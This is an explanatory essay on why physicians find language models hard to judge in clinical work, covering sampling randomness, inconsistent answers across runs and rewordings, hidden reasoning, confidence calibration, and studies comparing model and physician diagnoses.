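# How hidden reasoning and inconsistent answers make it hard for experts to judge a language model in high-stakes work

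## What an expert needs to know about a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and it answers a question by doing this repeatedly. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now ask these models questions that come up in their work. A physician, for instance, types in a patient's symptoms and test results and gets one answer with a probable diagnosis and a suggested treatment. The physician must then decide whether to act on the answer, check it or set it aside, but sees little of how the model reached it and does not see what the model would have written on a second try or in reply to a slightly different question.

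The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 percent of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. That figure counts every kind of AI, including note-taking software, so the share who ask a model about a diagnosis is presumably smaller. Physicians find it hard to see what a model can do because it is opaque and its performance varies, according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They may accept its answers without scrutiny if they overrate it, or reject good advice if they underrate it.

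### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model is given the phrase "so long and thanks for" and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is high for "all" and very low for "of". The software picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the phrase, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. If the software picked "all", "the" becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of .77. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. Each prediction depends on the tokens already picked, so an answer that happens to open with one diagnosis will tend to go on to support it.

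A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Behind the probabilities lie raw scores, one for each token. The software divides every score u by the temperature τ and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1, with the formula p = exp(u/τ) / Σ exp(u/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* works this through for a toy vocabulary of four words:

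| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

Two runs on this phrase would pick different words about two times in three at temperature 1 and about one time in ten at temperature 0.1. Most such differences are harmless, but in a medical answer one early token can determine whether the text goes on to call a growth benign or malignant.

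As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks the most likely token every time, so the same question should produce the same text. The text can still vary because of how servers carry out the arithmetic. Users are also losing the ability to set the temperature. According to Pozo Ramos in *temperature*, a reference entry for programmers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models later than Claude Opus 4.6. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reports the same restriction at OpenAI.

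### Why a high average does not settle the case at hand

Developers usually report a model's capability, meaning what it can do on a kind of task, as average accuracy over a fixed set of test questions. The physician needs something else, namely whether this answer, about this patient, deserves belief. That is a matter of reliability: how steadily and predictably the model performs across repeated runs, rewordings and cases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot tell a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. (They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, but the point holds for a single answer too.)

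Two models can each average 80 percent on the same 100 questions but differ in consistency. Model A gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong every time, while model B has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right on every attempt. A user can learn which topics to avoid with model A, but not with model B. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with an outcome consistency score. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. Model A scores a perfect 1, since p is always 1 or 0, and model B scores 0.36. Consistency does not imply correctness, because model A gets a perfect score despite answering 20 questions wrong every time, and asking it again will never expose those errors.

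An early 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that January to answer consumers' medical questions, shows how uneven a real product's performance can be. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes how investigators presented 60 clinician-written patient cases under 16 sets of conditions, producing 960 responses. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Someone who had watched it handle ten strokes well would have learned very little about how it handled ketoacidosis, and an overall average would not have revealed the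 gap either. The product may have improved since.

### What varies, and what stays out of sight

A model's performance can vary between cases, as it did there. It can also vary between runs, when the model gives different answers to the same question with the same wording, mostly because it picks its words partly at random.

A language model may change its answer when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested nine models that interpret medical images, with rephrasings such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", and found that even the most capable general-purpose ones reversed some answers. The type of rephrasing mattered more than the choice between most of the models. Leading questions can also change the answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which positively and negatively framed questions led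 to contradictory answers about identical clinical evidence. Wallace (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, compared 6,614 pairs of medical questions on eight models and found no evidence that professional vocabulary protects against this, as the effect of framing did not differ significantly between technical and plain language.

Answers can also change when the provider replaces the model with a new version. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to twelve clinical scenarios in April 2024 with their answers in March 2025. Gemini had changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes towards the medical guidelines and sometimes away from them. Newer models show the same irregularity in essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4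 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6 by more than it had risen. Updates can also be frequent. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list four new models for general use between 22 September and 9 November.

A language model is opaque partly because its computation is too large for anyone to follow. Liao and Vaughan wrote in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind a model's output, and the largest models have since grown to trillions of learned numbers.

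The reasoning a model writes before its answer may also be hidden. By default, developers who build on Claude Opus 5.5 don't receive this text, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the model may decline requests to reproduce it. Even when the reasoning is shown, it may not reflect what led to the answer.

Finally, a chat product can add instructions, search results and filters that the user never sees, and *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that providers update many models without changing their names. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected to a review of mental-health studies because "GPT-4" covered several releases whose behaviour differed materially. A physician who looks up how well "GPT-4" did may therefore be reading about a model that is no longer available.

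### Two properties of stated confidence

One possible solution is to have the model give a confidence level with each answer. Whether this helps depends on two properties that people easily confuse. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

If a model labels each of 100 answers "80% sure" and 80 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But the labels don't help the user find the 20 errors, because every answer has the same one. The usual measure of discrimination is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one when each right answer is paired with each wrong one. In this example, the confidence is equal in all 1,600 pairs, so the right answer never has the higher confidence.

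Suppose another model attaches "99% sure" to its 80 right answers and "90% sure" to its 20 wrong ones. Its calibration is poor, since none of the answers at 90% is right. But its discrimination is perfect, and a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error by checking only the answers below 95%. A combined score can hide this difference between the models. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), is 0.160 for the first model and 0.162 for the second.

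A physician judging a single answer needs discrimination, which has improved less consistently than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but it had barely improved on a broader set of assistant tasks and had got worse in some of the newest models.

### Taking the right advice and leaving the wrong

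How a user acts on an answer is separate from how good the answer is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor adopts a mistaken diagnosis that does not fit the patient's symptoms.

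*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results from an experiment in which an AI system gave correct advice on 75 percent of trials. The table shows what people did, as a share of all trials. The figures for accepted advice come from subtraction.

| | Person accepted the advice | Person overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Advice was wrong | 15.3% (over-reliance) | 9.7% |

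Participants overrode the system on nearly a third of trials, but more than two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, and participants still accepted some 60 percent of the wrong advice. They responded appropriately on 63.9 percent of trials, accepting correct advice on 54.2 percent and overriding wrong advice on 9.7 percent. Someone who accepted everything unread would have scored 75 percent. Participants therefore did worse than blind acceptance, but the comparison also exposes a weakness in the measure, because blind acceptance involves no judgement and scores well only when the system is usually right. It also shows why telling users to be more sceptical is a weak remedy. Unless they can tell good advice from bad, most of the additional advice they reject will be good.

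### Why expertise helps only partly

Experts ought to do better than this, and on some answers they surely do. A cardiologist will immediately spot a wrong dose of a familiar drug. But there is little evidence on how much better experts do. Only two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included people with expertise in the subject or in AI. Experts also have most reason to ask about the things they know least well, and they are least equipped to check those answers.

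How much work a check takes depends on the task. Epocrates quotes a clinician who reviews all the notes drafted by an "ambient scribe", software that listens to consultations. This is feasible because the clinician was in the room. A summary of the medical literature is harder to check fully, because that requires reading the papers, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Checking and correcting a model's answers can take up all the time the model saves, as some invented but plausible figures show. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to settle a question alone and eight minutes to verify a model's answer. For 100 questions, verification takes 800 minutes, compared with 1,000 minutes for unaided work. If 20 answers are wrong, redoing them takes another 200 minutes and eliminates the saving. If a signal identified those 20 answers in advance, the lawyer could verify and redo only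 those, in 360 minutes. Without such a signal, the lawyer has to decide what to verify based on a general impression of how good the model is. Xu and colleagues set out to measure such impressions among physicians.

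## Physicians rank six models on nine patient cases

Xu and colleagues had models and physicians work through the same patient cases, then asked other physicians to judge the results. Five senior physicians wrote nine cases, some common and some rare, in infectious disease, orthopaedics, neurology, gastroenterology and cardiology. Six general-purpose models worked through every case: Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, o3 and o3-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B from Alibaba. Three physicians also worked through each case: a senior specialist in the field, a junior one and a physician from another field.

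The models and physicians started with only the patient's complaint. They questioned a virtual patient (another language model), which gave out symptoms and test results only when asked. They then wrote down their diagnoses, their reasoning and the principles of treatment.

A case of abdominal pain and vomiting shows how much the models' questions mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about stool and gas, requested a CT scan and diagnosed severe acute pancreatitis. DeepSeek-V3 stopped after an ultrasound and a blood count and diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder with gallstones. The evaluators ranked Gemini's analysis first and DeepSeek's last.

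### What the physicians looked for

To find the criteria, Xu and colleagues asked 11 physicians to think aloud while they read the analyses. All 11 stressed the questioning, which they said should follow a line of reasoning and not look like guesswork. They also treated the diagnosis as the core of the analysis. One said, "if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest inquiry logic won't help." But they could accept an analysis with a specific diagnostic error if its general direction and treatment were sound. Xu and colleagues called this quality clinical acceptability and made it the last of seven criteria.

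Another 37 physicians then evaluated the analyses. Each took at least one set of three cases, so about twenty physicians judged each case. For each case, each physician sorted the nine analyses into good, medium and poor, ranked them within each group, and scored every analysis from 1 to 5 on the seven criteria.

### Turning rankings into a score

The Perceived Capability Score is a weighted sum of the seven criterion scores, V = w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇. Xu and colleagues chose the weights with a Bradley–Terry regression, a method that treats a ranking as a set of contests between pairs. A ranking of nine analyses contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the model gives the probability that an evaluator places analysis i above analysis j:

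P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)))

Two analyses with equal sums each have a 50 percent chance of being ranked above the other. If one sum is a point higher, that analysis has a 73 percent chance, and if it is two points higher, an 88 percent chance. The regression finds the weights that make the evaluators' actual rankings most probable. A model's Perceived Capability Score is the average V of its analyses.

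Xu and colleagues fitted the weights on 70 percent of the data. On the rest, the weighted sums matched the physician's order for 86 percent of pairs, or about 31 of the 36 in a typical ranking. Because the same physician supplied both the scores and the ranking, on the same screen, this shows only that evaluators ranked in line with their own scores, and they could still have misjudged the models.

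All seven weights were positive, but Xu and colleagues do not list them. They report the effects from a second regression, which accounts for differences between cases, evaluators and analysis authors. The last column of the table converts those effects into odds, showing how much one extra point on a criterion multiplies the odds of a better rank if the other six scores stay the same.

| Criterion | What the evaluator asked | Odds multiplied by |
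|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | Could one act on this in practice, with the risks in view? | 1.79 |
| Logic of the inquiry | Were the questions structured, relevant and necessary? | 1.55 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Is the diagnosis correct? | 1.43 |
| Soundness of reasoning | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | 1.39 |
| Completeness of treatment | Does the plan cover complications and follow-up? | 1.30 |
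| Completeness of diagnosis | Does it cover secondary conditions? | 1.26 |
| Appropriateness of treatment | Does the plan fit clinical guidelines? | 1.20 |

Acceptability had the largest weight, but it is already close to an overall verdict. Its definition includes the coherence of the reasoning, the feasibility of the plan and awareness of risk, so we would expect it to match the overall ranking. Accuracy came third, although the interviewed physicians had called the diagnosis decisive. Accuracy scores were closely correlated with reasoning scores (0.76), and a regression divides the weight between correlated criteria, so physicians may well care more about a correct diagnosis than the table suggests.

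### Where the models placed

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest overall. Senior specialists ranked just below them, with results that varied more from case to case. Junior specialists ranked in the middle, alongside Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. Physicians working outside their field ranked lowest among the physicians and below nearly every model.

Only eight physicians wrote analyses for the comparison, and the "senior" specialists among them were between 30 and 33 years old. Some "junior specialists" came from a neighbouring field. For example, a neurologist took the cardiology cases. A breast surgery resident was the non-specialist on five of the nine cases, including one in cardiology. The best models did outrank a specialist in their early thirties on a written exercise, but this doesn't show how they would compare with a consultant who has twenty years' experience. All six models have since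 had successors, so the ranking is also out of date and probably understates how well current models would do.

Evaluators agreed only in part, and how much they agreed depended on the case. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, and found values from 0.39 to 0.67. With twenty evaluators, this means two physicians' rankings would correlate at about 0.36 on average for the case with the least agreement and 0.65 for the case with the most. The two cases with the least agreement were a rare disease affecting several organ systems and a common heart condition, so rarity alone does not explain the disagreement. On such cases, a physician who asks one colleague how good a model's work was will get an answer that depends a fair amount on which colleague they ask.

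The evaluators' comments also describe faults that don't show in the rankings. One model suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have handled it. Another proposed high-dose diuretics for a severely malnourished patient with tuberculosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the rare multi-system disease, which most of the other models and physicians missed, but its reasoning was too incoherent to support the diagnosis.

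### Against a diagnostic benchmark

Xu and colleagues compared their scores with results on *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built from 1,113 difficult cases reported in ten leading medical journals. The model receives the history, examination and test results all together and lists five possible diagnoses. Xu and colleagues used the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was right. GPT-4o grades the answers and accepts only a diagnosis identical to the published one, so a closely related disease counts as wrong. The best model in the original test, o3, scored 51 percent.

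Models with higher accuracy on the benchmark generally had higher Perceived Capability Scores, but the gains shrank towards the top. Xu and colleagues based this conclusion on a smoothed curve, which explained 97 percent of the variation between models, compared with 90 percent for a straight line. But there were only six models, and a flexible curve will nearly always fit six points more closely than a straight line does. Each part of this curve was based on about four of them. The overall rise is fairly convincing, but six models are too few to show whether the flattening is real.

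DeepSeek-V3, at the low end of the curve, scored about 4 percent on the benchmark, but Xu and colleagues found that it performed at about the level of the junior physicians. Part of this gap comes from how Zhu and colleagues built the benchmark. To remove easy cases, they discarded every case that DeepSeek-V3 or either of two other models solved in two attempts, so DeepSeek-V3 faced only cases it had already failed twice.

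If the flattening is real, the choice of cases could explain it. Several strong models can all solve a common case, so it doesn't show which is best, whereas a benchmark of very hard cases reveals their differences. A physician who tries two good models on everyday questions might likewise see no difference between them until the first unusual patient.

Xu and colleagues also tested which criteria the benchmark leaves out. For each criterion, they randomly shuffled the models' scores 10,000 times, each time recalculating the ranking and checking whether it had moved substantially closer to the benchmark's. If shuffling the scores on a criterion brings the two rankings closer, the benchmark probably gives that criterion little weight. This happened 8,065 times for acceptability and 7,143 times for the logic of the inquiry, compared with 147 times for diagnostic accuracy.

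This was partly unavoidable, because the model receives all the test results at once and doesn't have to decide what to investigate, and the judge sees only a diagnosis and so can't grade a treatment. The finding still matters to anyone who reads such scores, because a physician who relies on a model to suggest the next test needs a skill that this benchmark doesn't measure. DeepSeek-V3 lost the pancreatitis case because it lacked that skill.

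### Grading with the answer in view

The evaluators had the reference diagnosis and treatment on the screen next to each analysis. A physician at the bedside doesn't have these reference answers. The study therefore shows what physicians value in an analysis once they know the right answer, but not whether they could tell a right analysis from a wrong one without it. It also doesn't show whether they could use a model's past answers to predict where it will fail, which is a different skill.

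*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which arises when a system's output makes sense to clinicians and fits their own reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the system performs reliably across patients and settings. Criteria such as the logic of the inquiry mostly concern intrinsic trust, so a model could do well on them and still be wrong too often to use.

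Xu and colleagues gave opacity and performance variability as reasons why physicians misjudge models, but their experiment tested neither. They did not vary how much of a model's reasoning the evaluators could see. Each model analysed each case only once, so its rank on a case might have been different on another run.

The paper does not state whether the evaluators knew which analyses came from models. Xu and colleagues put all nine into a uniform style, which would have hidden some clues. But several quoted comments refer to "the LLM", so some evaluators knew or guessed.

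Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might expect. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians put dilemmas from their own practice to three models and rated the answers. The same physicians later rated answers to new dilemmas without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. The median rating for the models' answers was 4 out of 5 both times. However, the two rounds are hard to compare because the questions differed and the physicians operated the models themselves only in the first. The sample was also very small.

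### Choosing between answers without a key

Two larger studies come closer to the situation of a physician with no reference answer. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians submitted their own questions to a website and saw answers from two unnamed models. They picked the answer they preferred, casting 1,571 votes in all. Half of them took less than a minute per pair.

Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have mentioned detail more often because it is easy to see, while accuracy takes work to check, even if they don't care about detail more. The votes put GPT-4o above o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers could win such contests.

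Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested that worry in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 736 clinicians voted between answers from 13 models, with GPT-5 among the newest, and also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46 percent of the votes with full ratings, the clinician rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. In 39 percent, the clinician rated it no higher for accuracy.

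Most of these pairs were ties, so the problem is smaller than those figures suggest. Clinicians chose an answer they rated more harmful in only 4 percent of votes, and one they rated less accurate in 2 percent. If both answers are safe, it is reasonable to choose the clearer one. It would be more troubling if clinicians missed errors in answers they liked, and their own ratings can't show whether they did.

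Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (0.59 against 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing). They conclude that surface features outweigh safety. But the gap is small, and completeness is hardly a surface feature when the missing item is a necessary test. A more cautious interpretation is that clinicians' votes partly reflect safety, but also reflect so much else that nobody can infer safety from the votes alone.

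The same data show that a general impression of a model can mislead, because the quality of answers varied widely by topic. Clinicians found serious faults in 90 percent of the answers about electrocardiograms and in under 4 percent of those about reproductive health. They also judged 39 percent of answers to longer questions inaccurate, compared with 24 percent for shorter ones. The models almost never refused or referred the case onwards in either group, so their manner gave readers no sign that answers to the harder questions were less reliable.

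### How clinicians say they decide

People may act differently when comparing two anonymous answers on a website than when a patient is waiting. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German physicians in training for general practice between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference service.

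Fourteen trainees used models as a source of ideas, often to find diagnoses they had not considered. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Twelve compared answers with guidelines or standard reference works. Nine relied on their own knowledge to filter out mistakes, six looked up the sources the model cited, and six questioned the model further. Four said they discarded an answer if a contradiction persisted.

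Trainees can rely on their own knowledge to catch a model's errors only in familiar subjects. One trainee said that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Twelve had caught a model giving false or contradictory information, often invented references, but others may have missed such errors.

Nine trainees also used a model to confirm a judgement they had already made. Several said that a general practitioner, unlike a hospital doctor, has no senior colleague nearby to ask. The value of this confirmation depends on how the physician asks for it. Suppose a physician and a model are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, and only two diagnoses are possible. When they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time. But if the physician names the suspected diagnosis in the question and the model just repeats it, they are right only 80 percent of the time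 when they agree. One trainee raised this risk, and nine mentioned a false sense of security.

Fourteen of the 17 physicians interviewed said the decision remained theirs, though three said a model's answer had come close to strongly swaying them. The interviews record how cautious the physicians believe they are, and all 17 volunteered from a pool of 48, so their accounts probably overstate how cautious the average user is.

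Some trainees thought that less experienced doctors were easier to influence. That fits a survey of 67 professionals, *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, in which resident doctors gave ChatGPT's answers an average trust rating of 6.5 and board-certified physicians gave them 5.4. The certified physicians' greater experience may have helped them see faults in the answers, or they may have been less used to chatbots.

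The checks that Dreher and colleagues list do not include asking the model the same question again to see whether its answer changes.

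## One hospital question asked five times

A physician can easily check whether a model's recommendation changes by opening a new chat and pasting in the same text. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) did this with four decisions that come up on ordinary hospital wards in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. They chose decisions on which guidelines give little direction and doctors are known to differ, so none has a single right answer.

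The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Grok 3 from xAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and OpenEvidence, a model trained on biomedical literature. Between 24 March and 8 April 2025, they put each question to each model five times on its public website, for a total of 120 responses. They used the default settings and started a new session every time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert hospital doctor and asked what it would do and why. They asked no follow-up questions.

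Landon and colleagues counted every response as a yes or a no, however firmly the model worded it. They scored consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the model's more common answer. With two possible answers and five runs, the score can only be 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6, so the scores of 0.6 in this study are the lowest possible.

### A haemoglobin of 6.9

The first patient is a 58-year-old man in hospital with heart failure, who also has coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease. His haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has been between 7 and 7.5 grams per decilitre throughout his stay. On the sixth day it is 6.9. Should he have a transfusion today? A common threshold for transfusion is 7, so applying it strictly favours giving him blood. But 6.9 is barely below his usual level, and the extra fluid could overload his failing heart.

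| Model | Majority answer | Consistency | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Observe | 0.8 | Check again tomorrow, transfuse if the level keeps falling |
| o1 | Transfuse | 1.0 | One unit now, then a new blood count |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Observe | 0.6 | Hold off, look for the cause, consider asking a cardiologist |
| Grok 3 | Transfuse | 0.6 | One unit, slowly, with a drug that removes fluid |
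| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Transfuse | 0.8 | Transfuse now and look for the cause |
| OpenEvidence | Transfuse | 1.0 | Transfuse now |

Of the 30 responses, 20 favoured transfusion. The models that advised it relied on the threshold, while the two that advised waiting stressed the risk of overload and the patient's stability. Yet both groups drew on much the same material. GPT-4o cited the guidelines of the American Association of Blood Banks and advised waiting, while Grok 3 and OpenEvidence cited the same association and advised transfusing. Four models listed the absence of symptoms as a consideration, but the vignette gives no information on whether the anaemia was causing any, and a colleague would probably have asked.

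A yes-or-no count leaves out a lot about Grok 3's plan, which already addresses the worry about fluid by giving one unit slowly with a diuretic. Some of the reversals between runs may be small shifts in a close judgement, but they would still change whether the patient gets blood today.

### The other three decisions

The second patient takes apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She came in with a bleeding ulcer, which the doctors sealed, and two days later she wants to go home. Should she restart the drug before she leaves? The third patient has nearly recovered from pneumonia, but his creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen overnight from 1.6 to 1.85. Can he go home today? The fourth also takes apixaban and must stop it for a procedure on her arteries. Should she take a different anticoagulant while she is off it,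 which doctors call "bridging"?

| Model | Restart apixaban? | Discharge today? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes (0.8) | Yes (1.0) | No (1.0) |
| o1 | No (0.6) | No (1.0) | No (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No (1.0) | No (0.8) | No (1.0) |
| Grok 3 | No (0.6) | Yes (0.8) | Yes (0.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes (0.8) | No (1.0) | No (0.6) |
| OpenEvidence | Yes (1.0) | Yes (1.0) | No (1.0) |

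The models split evenly on the first two of these questions, but only Grok 3 favoured bridging, which guidelines generally advise against for drugs like apixaban. It was also the only model to mention that this patient's stroke risk was higher than that of the people in the main trial, which is a reasonable ground for departing from the guideline. A clinician who went with the majority of models would have missed this argument.

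All five runs agreed in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and question. They split four to one in six combinations and three to two in the other six. Two runs picked at random disagree 40 percent of the time in a four-to-one split and 60 percent of the time in a three-to-two split. Averaged over all 24 combinations, two runs disagree 25 percent of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often a clinician who asked twice would see the recommendation reversed.

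Grok 3 had the lowest average consistency, 0.65. A coin tossed five times for each question would average 0.69. Grok 3 may have been guessing, but four questions are far too few to conclude that it was.

### What one answer reveals, and what five reveal

Suppose a model recommends a transfusion in 80 percent of runs and says the patient doesn't need one in the other 20 percent. A clinician who asks once sees only one of these answers and can't tell from it that the model sometimes gives the other.

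Asking a model the same question five times can fail to reveal that its answers vary. If the model recommends transfusion with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all five agree is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. For p = 0.8 this is 0.328 + 0.0003, or about 33 percent. So about a third of clinicians who asked five times would get the same recommendation every time, even though the model gives the opposite one in an average of one run out of five. The last column of the table below gives the chance that most of the five runs contradict the model's more frequent answer.

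| Share of runs recommending transfusion | All five runs agree | Majority of five misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 32% |
| 80% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.1% |

If a model in Landon and colleagues' study has a true split of 60 to 40, its "majority answer" would come out the other way in about 32 percent of repeats of the whole experiment, so labels such as "Grok 3: transfuse" are quite fragile.

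In practice, the clinician doesn't know the split and has to infer it from the answers. A model that gives a particular answer only 55 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of giving it five times in a row. If every split seemed equally likely beforehand, five matching answers leave a 26 percent chance that the model gives this answer in fewer than 80 percent of runs. To rule out anything below 90 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of error, the clinician would need 29 matching answers in a row, which nobody collects on a ward round.

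Disagreement is more informative. Two different answers prove that the model can go either way, which is a good reason to follow Landon and colleagues' advice to ask again or try a second model. But even if a clinician knew exactly how often the model gave each answer, they wouldn't know how likely each answer was to be right for the patient. If a model recommends transfusion in 80 percent of runs, it doesn't follow that transfusion has an 80 percent chance of being right.

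### Doctors disagree too

Landon and colleagues acknowledge in a post for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that six doctors would probably have disagreed about these patients too. They were more surprised that the same model so often gave different answers about the same patient. But if the arguments really are balanced, a model that gives one answer in 60 percent of runs reflects the state of medical knowledge better than one that always gives the same answer.

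However, the clinician normally sees only one run. None of the six models explicitly described the cases as uncertain. Most weighed risks against benefits, and those that advised against transfusion used phrases like "I might hold off." But a reader can't tell from such a hedge that the next run may recommend the opposite.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians may reasonably reach different conclusions depending on their specialty, but can explain their reasoning and put the difference in context. A cardiologist who worries about fluid and a colleague who goes by the threshold can quickly work out where they disagree. A model's response also includes reasons, but they support whichever answer it happened to reach on that run.

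This reply seems right to me only for colleagues who take that minute, so it needs some care.

 

Landon and colleagues did not have physicians answer the vignettes, and a doctor who could not remember the first four times might give inconsistent answers too. A doctor in a hurry also gives one answer without explaining how they reached it. The experiment allowed no follow-up questions, so nobody could ask the models what would have changed their recommendations.

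OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation in all 20 of its runs, and its answers were the briefest and most concrete. A physician who tested the models by repeating questions would trust it most. But medicine has not settled these questions, and on restarting apixaban and on discharge, three of the other five models gave the opposite recommendation. On apixaban, OpenEvidence was the only model that mentioned neither the patient's stroke risk nor further steps such as a drug to protect the stomach. It did express some doubt, calling restarting "reasonable" and allowing a wait of up to seven days. Landon and colleagues note that such concreteness appeals to busy clinicians and can mask the underlying uncertainty.

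### The same patient in different words

Shyr and colleagues take two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree under different conditions that the investigators specify in advance. Landon and colleagues never changed the prompt, so they measured repeatability. Clinicians also need reproducibility, because two doctors rarely describe a patient in the same words.

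*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on medical cases and altered versions of them. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient's message more emotional or more hesitant. The models and physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The study treated the physicians' majority verdict on the original version as the right answer.

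GPT-4o was right on 91.7 percent of the original decisions, slightly above the physicians' 90.5 percent, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's message was reworded in more colourful language. Even with the original wording, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording tended to make this worse. A patient might therefore get an extra scan because their message sounded anxious or vivid.

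Rewording a case can accidentally change its clinical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average. The models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points, for MedGemma-27B, and 14.2 points, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, with GPT-4o falling 3.6. Selecting cases this way partly guarantees that the physicians look steady, so the gap probably overstates their advantage over the models. The selection does less to explain the models' losses. MedGemma, whose accuracy fell least, also had the lowest accuracy of the models on the original cases.

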